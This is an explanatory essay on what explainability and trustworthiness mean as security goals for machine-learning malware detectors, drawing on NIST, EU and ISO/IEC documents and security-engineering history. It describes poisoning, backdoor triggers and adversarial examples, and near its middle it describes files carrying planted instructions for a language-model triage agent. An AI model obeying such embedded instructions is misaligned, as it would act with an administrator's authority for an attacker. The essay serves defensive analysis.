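# Explainability and trustworthiness as security goals for machine-learning systems: what they mean and how they can be measured

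## Attacks on machine-learning systems and the two goals set against them

Explainability and trustworthiness are two properties that researchers, governments and standards bodies ask of machine-learning systems, including those that protect computer networks. Roughly, an explainable system gives people an account of why it produced an output, and a trustworthy system deserves people's reliance on it, but people often use both words to mean different things. Security adds a further difficulty because an attacker wants the system to fail and may also benefit if it still looks explainable and trustworthy while failing.

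Most of the systems at issue are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories using a rule learned from examples rather than written by hand. A developer collects examples with known answers (such as files labeled malicious or harmless), describes each one by a set of measurable properties called features, and runs a training algorithm. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to minimize its errors on the examples. The developer then tests the model on examples kept out of training and, if the results are good enough, deploys it on new inputs whose answers are unknown.

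### A malware detector and its analyst

A detector might screen 100,000 files a day for a large organisation, 100 of them malicious. If it catches 99% of the malicious files, it raises 99 correct alarms and misses one file. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,900 harmless files, it adds about 100 false alarms. An analyst then faces about 200 alarms a day, about half of them false, even though the detector classifies about 99.9% of all files correctly.

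The cause is that malware is rare. If the rate of wrong flags rose from 0.1% to 1%, the detector would still look accurate, but the analyst would face almost 1,100 alarms, and ten out of eleven would be false. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the need for very low rates of both kinds of error as a particular burden of machine learning in cybersecurity. It adds that trying to meet all these demands together leaves models more open to attack.

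The detector shows a feature attribution beside each alarm to help the analyst decide which alarms to act on. The attribution gives every feature of the file a score, which is meant to show how much that feature influenced the verdict.

### What an attacker can do to the detector

Any claim about security needs a threat model specifying what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want to get one piece of malware past the detector, make it flag so many harmless files that its owner switches it off, or learn something confidential. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, to "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit files and see the verdicts. Vassilev and colleagues separate an attacker's control over the inputs from control over the training data, the labels, the model's parameters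 or the source code.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified so that a deployed model gets it wrong. In photographs, the change can be too small for a person to see. Modified malware must still run and do its damage. Researchers found a universal attack, one that works across many inputs, against Cylance's commercial malware detector. Black-box attackers often need fewer than 1,000 queries to find a working change, and some use less systematic methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

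Poisoning means interfering with a model during training, most simply by adding bad examples to the training data. Malware detectors are vulnerable to it because much of their data comes from strangers. On VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. An attacker can do this without controlling the labels, which anti-virus products often supply, just by choosing which files to submit.

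A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. In the detector, the trigger might be a particular string of bytes that makes any file containing it pass as harmless. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the test files do not contain the trigger.

The remaining two attacks steal information. In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a model and uses the answers to recover its parameters or build a close copy. A malware author can use the copy to test evasion in private. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the training examples, so one simple version of the attack treats an unusually small error on a record as a hint that the record was among them. If the detector's maker trained it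 on customers' files, a successful attack could reveal that a certain customer once held a certain document.

Much of modern cryptography rests on proofs that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most defences are used because they appear to work. People who depend on a detector therefore look for other reasons to rely on it, and an obvious one is an explanation of its decisions.

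### Three ways to compute a feature attribution

High accuracy does not show which patterns a model has learned. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out messages, but an explanation of one of its predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier would not have been as accurate on messages from other sources.

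That explanation was post-hoc: a separate method produced it after training had finished. A toy detector, far cruder than the one above, is enough to show how such methods work. It uses three yes-or-no features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent: whether the file is packed (*p*), meaning that its code stays compressed until it runs; whether it writes into another program's memory (*w*); and whether it carries a valid digital signature (*s*). Its suspicion score is

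score = 10 + 10*p* + 20*w* + 50*pw* − 10*s*

and it raises an alarm above 50. Packing and memory-writing are each mildly suspicious alone and very suspicious together, which is what the term 50*pw* expresses. An unsigned file that does both scores 90.

**Gradient.** *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) presents the gradient as a simple, intuitive explanation of a feature's influence. The gradient is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the score for the file in question changes as one feature rises and the others stay fixed. The slope is 10 + 50*w* = 60 for packing, 20 + 50*p* = 70 for memory-writing, and −10 for the signature. The first two add up to 130, but removing both features would lower the score by only 80. The gradient counts the shared 50 points twice because both slopes include them in full.

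**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them to get scores, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results. This simple model is called a local surrogate because it should imitate the original model near that one input but isn't expected to elsewhere.

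The toy detector allows only eight combinations of features, so LIME can query them all. Suppose that each change from the original file divides a copy's weight by four. The best-fitting sum is then −22 + 50*p* + 60*w* − 10*s*, and the attribution is 50, 60 and −10. This surrogate gives 88 for the original file, close to the true score of 90, but −22 for a file with none of the three features, whose true score is 10. The attribution also depends on the choice of weights. If all eight copies counted equally, packing would get 35 and memory-writing 45, even though the detector had not changed.

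*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP starts from the model's average score and reveals the file's features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the expected score. Because a feature's effect can depend on the order, SHAP averages that effect over all orders.

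Suppose that 20% of files are packed, 10% write into another program's memory and half are signed, and that these features occur independently. The average score is 10. If packing is considered first, it raises the expected score by 12, and memory-writing then adds 63. If memory-writing is considered first, it adds 27, and packing then adds 48. The missing signature adds 5 in any order. Averaged over the possible orders, packing adds 30, memory-writing 45 and the missing signature 5, which brings the score from 10 to 90.

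| Feature of the file | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed: yes | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Writes into another program's memory: yes | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Signed: no | −10 | −10 | 5 |

In the bottom row, the −10 means that adding a signature would lower the score by 10, and the 5 means that the lack of one puts this file 5 points above the average. Both values are correct, despite their opposite signs. An analyst who sees only a coloured bar beside the word "signature" could easily mistake one for the other.

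Lundberg and Lee argue for SHAP with a uniqueness theorem. Among attributions that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. First, the starting value and the scores must sum to the model's output. Second, a feature missing from the input must score zero ("missing" means unknown, so a signature known to be absent can still count). Third, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, that feature's score must not fall. LIME's weights are a matter of judgement and generally break the first or third condition, as the 88 above illustrates.

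The theorem does not specify how to treat features that the method has yet to reveal. Assuming that features are independent is convenient, but if signed programs are seldom packed, the average will include combinations that hardly exist. Exact scores also take too much computation when there are many features. For *M* features, the exact score of feature *i* is a weighted average, over every set *S* of the other features, of the change that *i* makes when it joins *S*, with weight |*S*|!(*M* − |*S*| − 1)!/*M*!. The number of possible sets of features doubles with each new feature and passes a billion at thirty. The scores an analyst sees are therefore usually estimates. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists strategies that include sampling combinations of features, weighted regression much like LIME's, and shortcuts for particular types of model.

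### Where the two goals came from

Explainability became a goal of defence research when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, its aim was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One of its two test areas closely resembles the malware example. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm, many of them false alarms, and must decide which to pursue. DARPA held that an explanation could be judged only by its effect on the user, and planned experiments that compared full explanations, partial ones and none. None of these experimental conditions included an attacker.

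About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved users' performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of reading them could also make performance worse. One project dealt with attacks and built an explanation tool for spotting poisoned classifiers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than existing automated systems working alone.

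Trustworthiness entered policy through the European Commission, which set up an expert group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). A first draft drew more than 500 comments. The final text of April 2019 states that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and turns this into seven requirements (European Commission, 2019, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*). One requirement covers resistance to attack and another covers explanation, which made explainability part of trustworthiness. In July 2020 the group added a checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves.

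The US Congress directed NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST worked on it for 18 months and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, according to Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence*. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and, like the European guidelines, lists both security and explainability as characteristics of a trustworthy system. NIST is now revising it, and in April 2026 released a concept note for a companion profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

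An organisation buying a malware detector can therefore ask the vendor for one that is both explainable and trustworthy, and cite reputable documents for each term. What would the detector have to do to meet those requirements? How could the buyer, or anyone else, check that it meets them even against malware authors who can query the detector, plant files in its training data and read the same documents?

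## "Trusted" and "trustworthy" in computer security

Computer security had separate definitions of "trusted" and "trustworthy" decades before anyone wrote ethics guidelines for AI. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, takes his definitions from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the rules that the system must enforce. A trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Anderson imagines an NSA employee selling secret keys to a Chinese diplomat in an airport toilet. Unless the agency authorised the sale, the employee is trusted but not trustworthy.

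"Trusted" describes a position in a system and doesn't imply reliability. An employee with access to the keys is trusted, whatever his character. A component can become trusted by accident if an engineer connects it where its failure would do damage. Redesigning a system so that a component no longer needs to be trusted usually makes the system safer.

### Why the trusted part should be small

In 1985 the US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, for rating computers that handle sensitive or classified information. It defines the trusted computing base as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a computer's security policy. If the base works, and administrators enter the right data (such as each user's clearance), the policy holds whatever the rest of the computer does. For example, even a buggy or malicious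 word processor outside the base cannot open a file that its user has no right to read.

The criteria drew on a 1972 report to the US Air Force by James P. Anderson's consulting firm, which introduced the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to access data or programs. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

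The requirement of small size supports the other two. The Center warned that the more code the base contains, the harder it is to be confident that the base meets the requirements in all circumstances. When developers add security to an existing system, the base spreads over much of that system, and evaluators can do little except test it. Because no test of anything as complex as a computer is exhaustive, the Center limited such systems to its lower classes. For the two highest classes, developers had to put significant engineering effort into keeping the base simple and excluding every module that was not critical to protection.

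There is also an economic reason. *Reflections on System Trustworthiness* (Neumann, 2007) argues that trustworthiness is expensive to build and demonstrate, so designers should minimise the number of parts that need it. Sometimes a single check at the end is enough. For example, if the recipient of a message can detect any alteration, nobody has to trust the relaying machines not to alter it, although they can still fail to deliver it.

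### Programs exempt from the rules

The criteria also describe a mathematical model of security policy that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s. The model gives every program and file a security level, made up of a rank (such as Secret) and a set of subject categories. One level dominates another if its rank is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories. A program may read a file only if the program's level dominates the file's. It may write to a file only if the file's level dominates the program's, a rule known as the *-property ("star property").

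Suppose a program reads file *a* and writes to file *b*. Writing "≥" for "dominates", the rules give

level(*b*) ≥ level(program) ≥ level(*a*)

so information can never move to a file whose level is lower than that of its source. This holds even if the program is a Trojan horse, a program with a useful function and hidden ones that misuse its user's access.

Some legitimate programs have to break the writing rule. For example, a program that removes the secret paragraphs from a report to produce a public version must read the secret file and write the public one. The model therefore allows exemptions, and the 1985 criteria call the exempt programs "trusted subjects". Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, had called them "trustworthy" and allowed the exemption only after someone had demonstrated that the program would not cause the kind of leak that the rule prevents. "Trustworthy" implied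 that someone had demonstrated this, while "trusted" implies only that the program is exempt from the rule, not that anyone has checked it.

### What counts as evidence

Anderson defines a "trustworthy" component by what it will do. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) gives a slightly different definition in its history of the vocabulary. In the 1980s, a trustworthy component was one that came with evidence that it could not fail in a way that violated security. A component can meet one definition without meeting the other, since one that nobody has examined might never fail and one with an excellent record might fail tomorrow. Buyers cannot observe future failures, so in practice they have to use the evidence-based definition.

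*Trust in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 1999), a US National Research Council committee report, defines trustworthiness more broadly for networked systems. A trustworthy system does what people expect, and nothing else, despite disruption in its environment, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks. It must also give people reason to believe that it will continue to do so. The committee included correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability, much as governments now define trustworthy AI by lists of properties. It warned that these properties can conflict. For example, extra copies of a component make a system more reliable but also give attackers more targets. Combining trustworthy components also does not guarantee a trustworthy system, because the components can interact badly.

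Neumann defines a trustworthy system as one that deserves trust to satisfy its expected requirements, and adds that any estimate of trustworthiness needs a logical basis for confidence. The difference between people's expectations and a system's requirements matters for malware detection. Schneider's committee noted that virus detectors work in particular contexts, against problems their designers had thought of, and that users often expect more of them than they should. If trustworthiness means doing what people expect, a detector that meets its specification can be untrustworthy because its users misunderstand it. A definition based on requirements avoids this problem, but under it a detector can count as trustworthy even if its requirements leave out the attack it will face.

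Evidence of this kind, and the confidence it justifies, is called assurance. In Anderson's framework, a dependable system needs a policy, mechanisms to carry it out, assurance, and incentives for the people who guard and maintain it. Assurance is how much each mechanism can be relied on, and how well the mechanisms work together. Anderson uses airport security to illustrate the difference between policy and assurance. The screeners who let the hijackers' knives through on 11 September 2001 were following the rules, which then permitted blades of up to three inches. The policy failed, and better evidence that the screeners did their job would not have helped. Airport screening also has poor assurance, since screeners find fewer than half of the real weapons that pass through.

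Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) defines assurance as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. A system therefore has a separate degree of assurance for each kind of failure. For example, a malware detector could have high assurance against crashing but very low assurance against missing disguised malware. The estimate can draw on who built the system and how, and on records such as failure rates, bug reports, breaches and insurance claims.

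Assurance also goes out of date. Modern angle grinders can open bank vaults in far less than the ten minutes for which laboratories certified them. Anderson thinks most people would now find it quaint to believe a device is secure because someone paid a laboratory $100,000 to test it five years ago. Customers increasingly need to know how long and how diligently the vendor will keep fixing the product. The 1985 criteria required evaluators to re-examine a system after any change that could affect its protection mechanisms, which for a malware detector would include every retraining.

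Schneider's committee acknowledged that testing can reveal flaws but cannot show that all of them have been found, and that proofs are practical only for certain small systems or specific properties. It also noted that all existing assurance methods assume the designers know what it means for the system to be correct. That assumption is especially doubtful for a learned malware detector. Developers train a model on examples largely because they cannot write down what makes a file malicious, so they have no complete specification to check it against.

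### Gollmann's case against the word "trust"

Gollmann concluded that security would be better off without the word "trust". One objection is that it has too many meanings. The name "trust management" was introduced in the 1990s for software that decides who may use a resource by examining credentials from several organisations. Later writers took the name literally and supposed that the software managed trust rather than access. In programming systems such as Java, "trusted code" means code that runs with many privileges. This fits the old definition, since a flaw in such code can do great harm, but the term sounds like a recommendation.

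The word "trusted" can also suggest a false reason for restricting access. Companies working on a joint project usually give their partners access only to the files the project needs, because the partners don't need the rest. If people describe everyone with access as trusted, this ordinary restriction starts to look like a sign that the partners are distrusted.

Gollmann's main example of confusion is "trusted computing", a project that an industry alliance began in 1999 to improve the security of personal computers. Its design depends on "roots of trust", components that must behave as expected because nobody could detect it if they didn't. These are trusted components in the original sense, but the alliance's glossary also describes them as the basis for reporting on the *trustworthiness* of the whole computer. Gollmann objected that this erased the distinction. The design does let a remote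 party check that a computer has the configuration its owner advertises. This is evidence of which software is running, but it does not reveal whether that software has a flaw that attackers can exploit.

Gollmann considers the problem most serious when specialists speak to the public. People outside the field understand "trusted" in its ordinary sense and take it as a promise. A vendor could truthfully call its malware detector a trusted part of a customer's defences, meaning that the customer is exposed if it fails, but the customer would probably feel reassured. Few customers could discover the mistake themselves because, according to Anderson, most consumers cannot assess anti-virus software.

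Gollmann himself answered this criticism by arguing that new problems take time to understand, and that researchers need placeholder words to discuss them in the meantime. He expected researchers to eventually replace "trust" with more precise terms.

This defence is reasonable for a word that starts out vague, but "trusted" had a clear technical meaning by 1985 and lost it when people borrowed the word for other purposes. "Trust" misleads because it is an everyday word with a favourable meaning, not because it is a placeholder. Gollmann mentions that the *-property got its odd name as a placeholder and kept it, but that name is harmless because people outside the field have no expectations about an asterisk.

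The reply works better for discussion among researchers, where "trustworthy AI" has given engineers, lawyers and philosophers a common subject, even though some philosophers doubt that a machine can be trustworthy at all. It works badly in a contract or a purchasing decision, where someone has to act on the word. The parties can then do what Gollmann wanted and replace the word with a statement of which component they depend on, what for, and on what evidence.

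### Which parts of a malware defence are trusted?

Suppose an organisation runs its malware detector on every incoming file, and its policy is to let no malicious file reach an employee's computer. How much of the system is trusted depends on what happens after the detector classifies a file.

If files that the detector classifies as harmless go straight to employees without another check, the detector is trusted to keep malware out, because letting through one malicious file breaks the policy. With the figures used earlier, it misses one of the 100 malicious files that arrive each day, so it breaks the policy daily even if no attacker adapts to it. It is therefore trusted but not trustworthy for this policy. Tests on held-out files could support a weaker policy, such as stopping 98% of malware, but only for malware that resembles the test files, and attackers can make malware that doesn't.

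The detector also makes a poor reference monitor. The organisation can route every file through it, but outsiders can tamper with it by planting files in its training data, and a large learned model is too complex to analyse or test completely. The trusted computing base therefore also includes everything that shapes the model, including the training data, the labels and the update channel.

Having an analyst review the alarms doesn't change this, because a missed file raises no alarm, so the analyst sees neither the file nor an attribution for it. If the analyst may release a flagged file because its attribution scores look benign, misleading scores can let malware in. The software that computes the scores is then part of the trusted computing base.

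Now suppose that a file must pass both the detector and a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs the file and records what it does. A small program, the gate, releases the file only if both checks find it harmless. This follows the principle of separation of privileges, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975 and Neumann recommends. It works like a lock that needs two keys. A failure of one check alone can no longer let malware in. The organisation trusts the gate, which can be simple enough to analyse thoroughly, and trusts that the two checks will not both miss the same malicious file.

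If the sandbox also misses 1% of malicious files, and the misses are independent, both checks will miss one malicious file in 10,000, or one every 100 days if 100 arrive each day. It is fair to assume that many accidental faults are independent, but Schneider's committee distinguished these from attacks, which can make several components fail together. A malware author can disguise a file's features to fool the detector and also delay its harmful behaviour until the sandbox has stopped watching. If the second check were another model trained on the same files, a single poisoning attack might defeat both. Testing each check separately doesn't measure how well the two withstand such attacks together, so the organisation needs evidence from people who have tried to beat both at once.

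Although neither check on its own is trusted to keep malware out, each is still trusted to deliver harmless files, because either can block one. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, independently of the other, adding the second check doubles false alarms from about 100 a day to about 200.

The organisation might instead give the alarms to an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Suppose it gives the agent an administrator's account so that the agent can open flagged files, release them and email the people who sent them. The organisation is then trusting the agent with everything the account permits, which may include switching off the detector and reading confidential documents, though it may think it is trusting the agent only to sort alarms.

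Attackers write some of the text the agent reads. A flagged file might contain instructions for the agent, and if it follows them, the attacker acts with an administrator's authority. Bell's rules apply almost unchanged. An agent that can read confidential documents and send email outside the organisation can move information from a high level to a low one, which the *-property forbids. Giving it both abilities makes it a trusted subject, and Bell would have required a demonstration that it would not leak anything. A good record on test tasks falls well short of that, because the tests cover only a few of the texts an attacker could write.

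A safer design applies what Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege, giving each component only the access it needs. The agent could have its own account, with permission to read flagged files and request their release, but not to read other documents or send email. The gate would keep the credential for releasing files and use it only if an analyst approved or both the detector and the sandbox found the file harmless. Most of the evidence would then concern the account's permissions and the gate, which engineers can inspect, rather than the model's behaviour, which they cannot predict for every input. The agent would still be trusted in one respect. If the analyst approves releases after reading only the agent's summary, a false summary can let malware in, and no restriction on its account prevents that.

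## Trustworthiness defined as a list of properties

Computer security defined a trustworthy component by the evidence that it would not fail, but official documents on AI mostly list properties that a system should have. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework, lists seven: a trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias kept under control.

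NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the full framework, calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows them as the base for the other characteristics. A malware detector that misses most malware therefore cannot be trustworthy, however good its explanations are. The diagram shows accountability and transparency as a vertical box because they relate to all the other characteristics. NIST asks developers to balance the characteristics according to how people will use the system.

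The European Commission's expert group also lists seven items: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Most of this overlaps with NIST's list, but the European list extends further beyond the system itself. For example, the electricity used to train a detector counts under environmental well-being but has no obvious place among NIST's characteristics.

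*Trustworthiness* (2022), an information technology vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". "Verifiable" here means that meeting the expectations can be measured and demonstrated with objective evidence. The vocabulary lists 15 characteristics as examples, and notes that the relevant ones depend on the product and its context. The 15 include security and transparency, but not explainability or fairness. Because the list is open, a buyer who expects explanations can add explainability. The supplier would then need objective evidence that the explanations are good enough.

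### Where security sits in each document

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turned parts of these lists into legal duties. The table compares it with the three definitions.

| Document | Form | Resistance to attack | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Seven characteristics | Under "secure and resilient" | Under "explainable and interpretable" |
| EU expert group | Seven requirements | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Part of "transparency" |
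| ISO/IEC | A definition with 15 examples | "Security", one of the examples | Absent, though "transparency" is an example |
| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems | Part of Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Part of Article 13, on transparency |

"Robustness" means different things in different documents. ISO/IEC define it as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A detector could meet that definition by working as well on files from a new branch office as on files from headquarters. The European guidelines include resistance to attack in robustness, and Vassilev and colleagues use the word for the ability to withstand attacks. A vendor could therefore truthfully call a detector robust in the ISO/IEC sense without having tested it against an attacker.

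The ISO/IEC definition of security also leaves a gap, because it covers resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to harm or damage a system. Anyone may upload files to a public service such as VirusTotal, so it's debatable whether the person who poisoned its ransomware labels did anything unauthorised.

The AI Act is more specific about attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It treats robustness mainly as resilience to errors and faults, and puts poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality under cybersecurity. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions they receive must also state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested,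 so transparency includes disclosing evidence about security.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products that EU safety law regulates have until 2 August 2028.

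Some other transparency duties already apply, but none of them requires anyone to explain a decision. Providers must ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificial. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the compliance date for generators that were on the market before August.

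The Act's high-risk duties probably do not apply to a malware detector. The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A buyer who wants the protection of Article 15 would have to write its requirements into the contract.

Governments also disagree about what the properties they list mean. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared guidance from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Six terms appeared in all five countries' documents: accountability, explainability or understandability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Validity and reliability, which NIST considers necessary for trustworthiness, were not among them. The countries' definitions differed, for example on what makes a system fair and who is accountable for an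 accident, and CSET thought the differences could hinder technology sharing. Even within the US government, the ethics frameworks of the Departments of Energy and Defense were poorly aligned.

### What the list is a list of

In *What does it mean for AI to be ‘trustworthy’?*, Assaad objects that the EU AI Act, a US executive order and Australia's national framework all promote trustworthy AI without defining trust. A list of properties does not settle what trustworthiness means either, because it can be read in several ways. It might be a definition, so that any system with all the properties is trustworthy. The properties might instead be evidence that a system deserves to be relied on. Or "trustworthy" might just be a convenient name for several separate goals.

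Two imaginary malware detectors help to choose between these readings. The opaque detector has withstood a year of attacks by skilled teams with full access to it, but nobody can say why it flags a particular file. The published detector flags a file if and only if the file is packed and writes into another program's memory. Anyone can understand this rule, including malware authors, who can evade it by leaving their files unpacked.

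If trustworthiness means having every property on the list, neither detector is trustworthy, because the opaque one lacks explainability and the published one lacks security. But an organisation that wants to keep malware out would hardly consider them equally bad. The definition could require only enough of each property, although the lists do not specify how much is enough. The European guidelines make some allowance for opaque models. When nobody can explain an output, they suggest other measures, such as keeping records that auditors can examine.

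If the listed properties are evidence of trustworthiness, the opaque detector isn't defective merely because it is opaque. People have one less way to check it, but its record against attackers may make up for that, except where backdoors are concerned. The published detector is easy to check, and checking it shows that nobody should rely on it to stop an attacker who has read the rule. Transparency helps people find out whether a system is trustworthy, but doesn't by itself make the system more trustworthy. Security doesn't fit this reading, because resisting attack is part of what the organisation relies on a detector to do.

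If the listed properties are separate goals, they give no overall verdict on a detector. The opaque detector meets the security goal but misses the explainability goal, and the published detector does the reverse. This reading describes both detectors accurately and also suits privacy, which protects employees whose documents a detector scans, whether or not they rely on it. But the word "trustworthy" then adds nothing, and a buyer would do better to name the goals.

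None of the readings fits every item. Security, safety and reliability are mostly things people rely on a system for. Transparency and explainability mostly help people check whether the system provides them, and privacy and fairness are obligations to everyone the system affects. The ISO/IEC definition fits this mixture best because it separates what people expect from how they verify it. Under that definition, the opaque detector can be trustworthy for an organisation that expects only resistance to attack and can check the record. The published detector can be trustworthy for finding packed memory-writers in an archive of old malware, where attackers can no longer alter the files.

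The weakness of the ISO/IEC definition is that it depends on expectations. A system can easily count as trustworthy if people expect little of it, and different people's expectations can conflict. For example, an analyst may expect to see the whole file that triggered an alarm, while the employee who owns the file expects the analyst not to read it. Somebody still has to decide whose expectations count and write them down as requirements.

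### Conflicts between accuracy, robustness and explainability

Some properties conflict for technical reasons. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less fair and less robust to attack, while systems optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. They conclude that it may not be possible to maximise all these properties together.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict for a certain artificial kind of data. In a malware version of their example, each file has one strong feature that points to the right answer 95% of the time and that an attacker cannot change. Each file also has many weak features, each only slightly better than a guess. Together the weak features are almost always right, but an attacker can reverse them all with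 small changes.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags only 1% of harmless files. In 5% of harmless files, the strong feature points to malware while the weak ones point to a harmless file. The detector can flag at most a fifth of these without exceeding its 1%. Now an attacker reverses the weak features of every malicious file. In 95% of them, the strong feature still points to malware but the weak ones now point to a harmless file. These look exactly like the unusual harmless files, so the detector flags at most a fifth of them too. The other 5% look like ordinary harmless files, and flagging those would use up the detector's 1% even faster. It therefore catches at most 19% of the malware (a fifth of 95%).

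A detector that used only the strong feature would catch 95% of the malware with or without the attack. But it would wrongly flag 5% of harmless files, or about 5,000 a day in the organisation described earlier. The proof shows that a developer can face this choice even with unlimited training data, though it does not show that real malware data has this structure.

The case for a conflict between explainability and robustness is much weaker. Vassilev and colleagues state that there are trade-offs between the two and cite two works, but neither is a study of that question. One is an empirical study of interpretability and fairness by Jabbari and colleagues. *SoK* (2023), a survey of conflicts between fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes what is evidently the same study, which found that the trade-off between interpretability and fairness was complex and depended on the data.

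The other bibliography entry mistakenly combines the title of a paper about the privacy of health data with the author names and link from *Explainable artificial intelligence* (Minh, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a general review. That review discusses a trade-off between explainability and performance, and lists security as a separate challenge. Vassilev (2025) nevertheless made the claim stronger in a set of slides, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, calling it "impossible" to maximise all the properties together and giving the trade-off between explainability and adversarial robustness as an example.

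There is evidence that the two can improve together, some of it in a paper that the NIST report cites when discussing a different conflict. Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with ones that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. Gradients followed edges and other features that people notice in a picture much more closely in the adversarially trained models than in the ordinary ones.

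A later experiment suggests that clear gradients can cause robustness as well as result from it. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), the correlation between gradients and image edges was +0.56 for robust models and −0.45 for ordinary ones. The researchers then trained a model to align its gradients with edges. This training alone gave 60% of the robustness that the best adversarial training achieves.

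*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that as image models became more robust, their gradients matched human perception better up to an intermediate level of robustness, then worse. It tested models trained with three methods for increasing robustness. As a proxy for the match with human perception, it compared their gradients with estimates of how to change an image to make it more typical of the data. On one set of images, the excessively robust models also lost accuracy.

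These results are about images, where people can see whether a gradient follows the outline of a dog. A malware analyst has no similar outline to check a file's gradient against. A gradient can also be easy to read without being a good explanation. The toy detector's gradient, for example, counted the same 50 points twice.

In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) studied decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions that a person can follow. They assumed that examples of different classes are well separated, so an attacker who can change each feature only by a limited amount cannot turn an example of one class into an example of another. Under this assumption, they proved limits on how large a tree needs to be and gave an algorithm with guarantees of accuracy, robustness and interpretability.

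The assumption may not hold for malware. If a detector uses yes-or-no features, an attacker who can flip enough of them can give a malicious file the same feature values as a harmless one. No detector restricted to those features could then tell the two files apart, whether or not its decisions could be explained. A better detector would need features that the attacker cannot change so easily.

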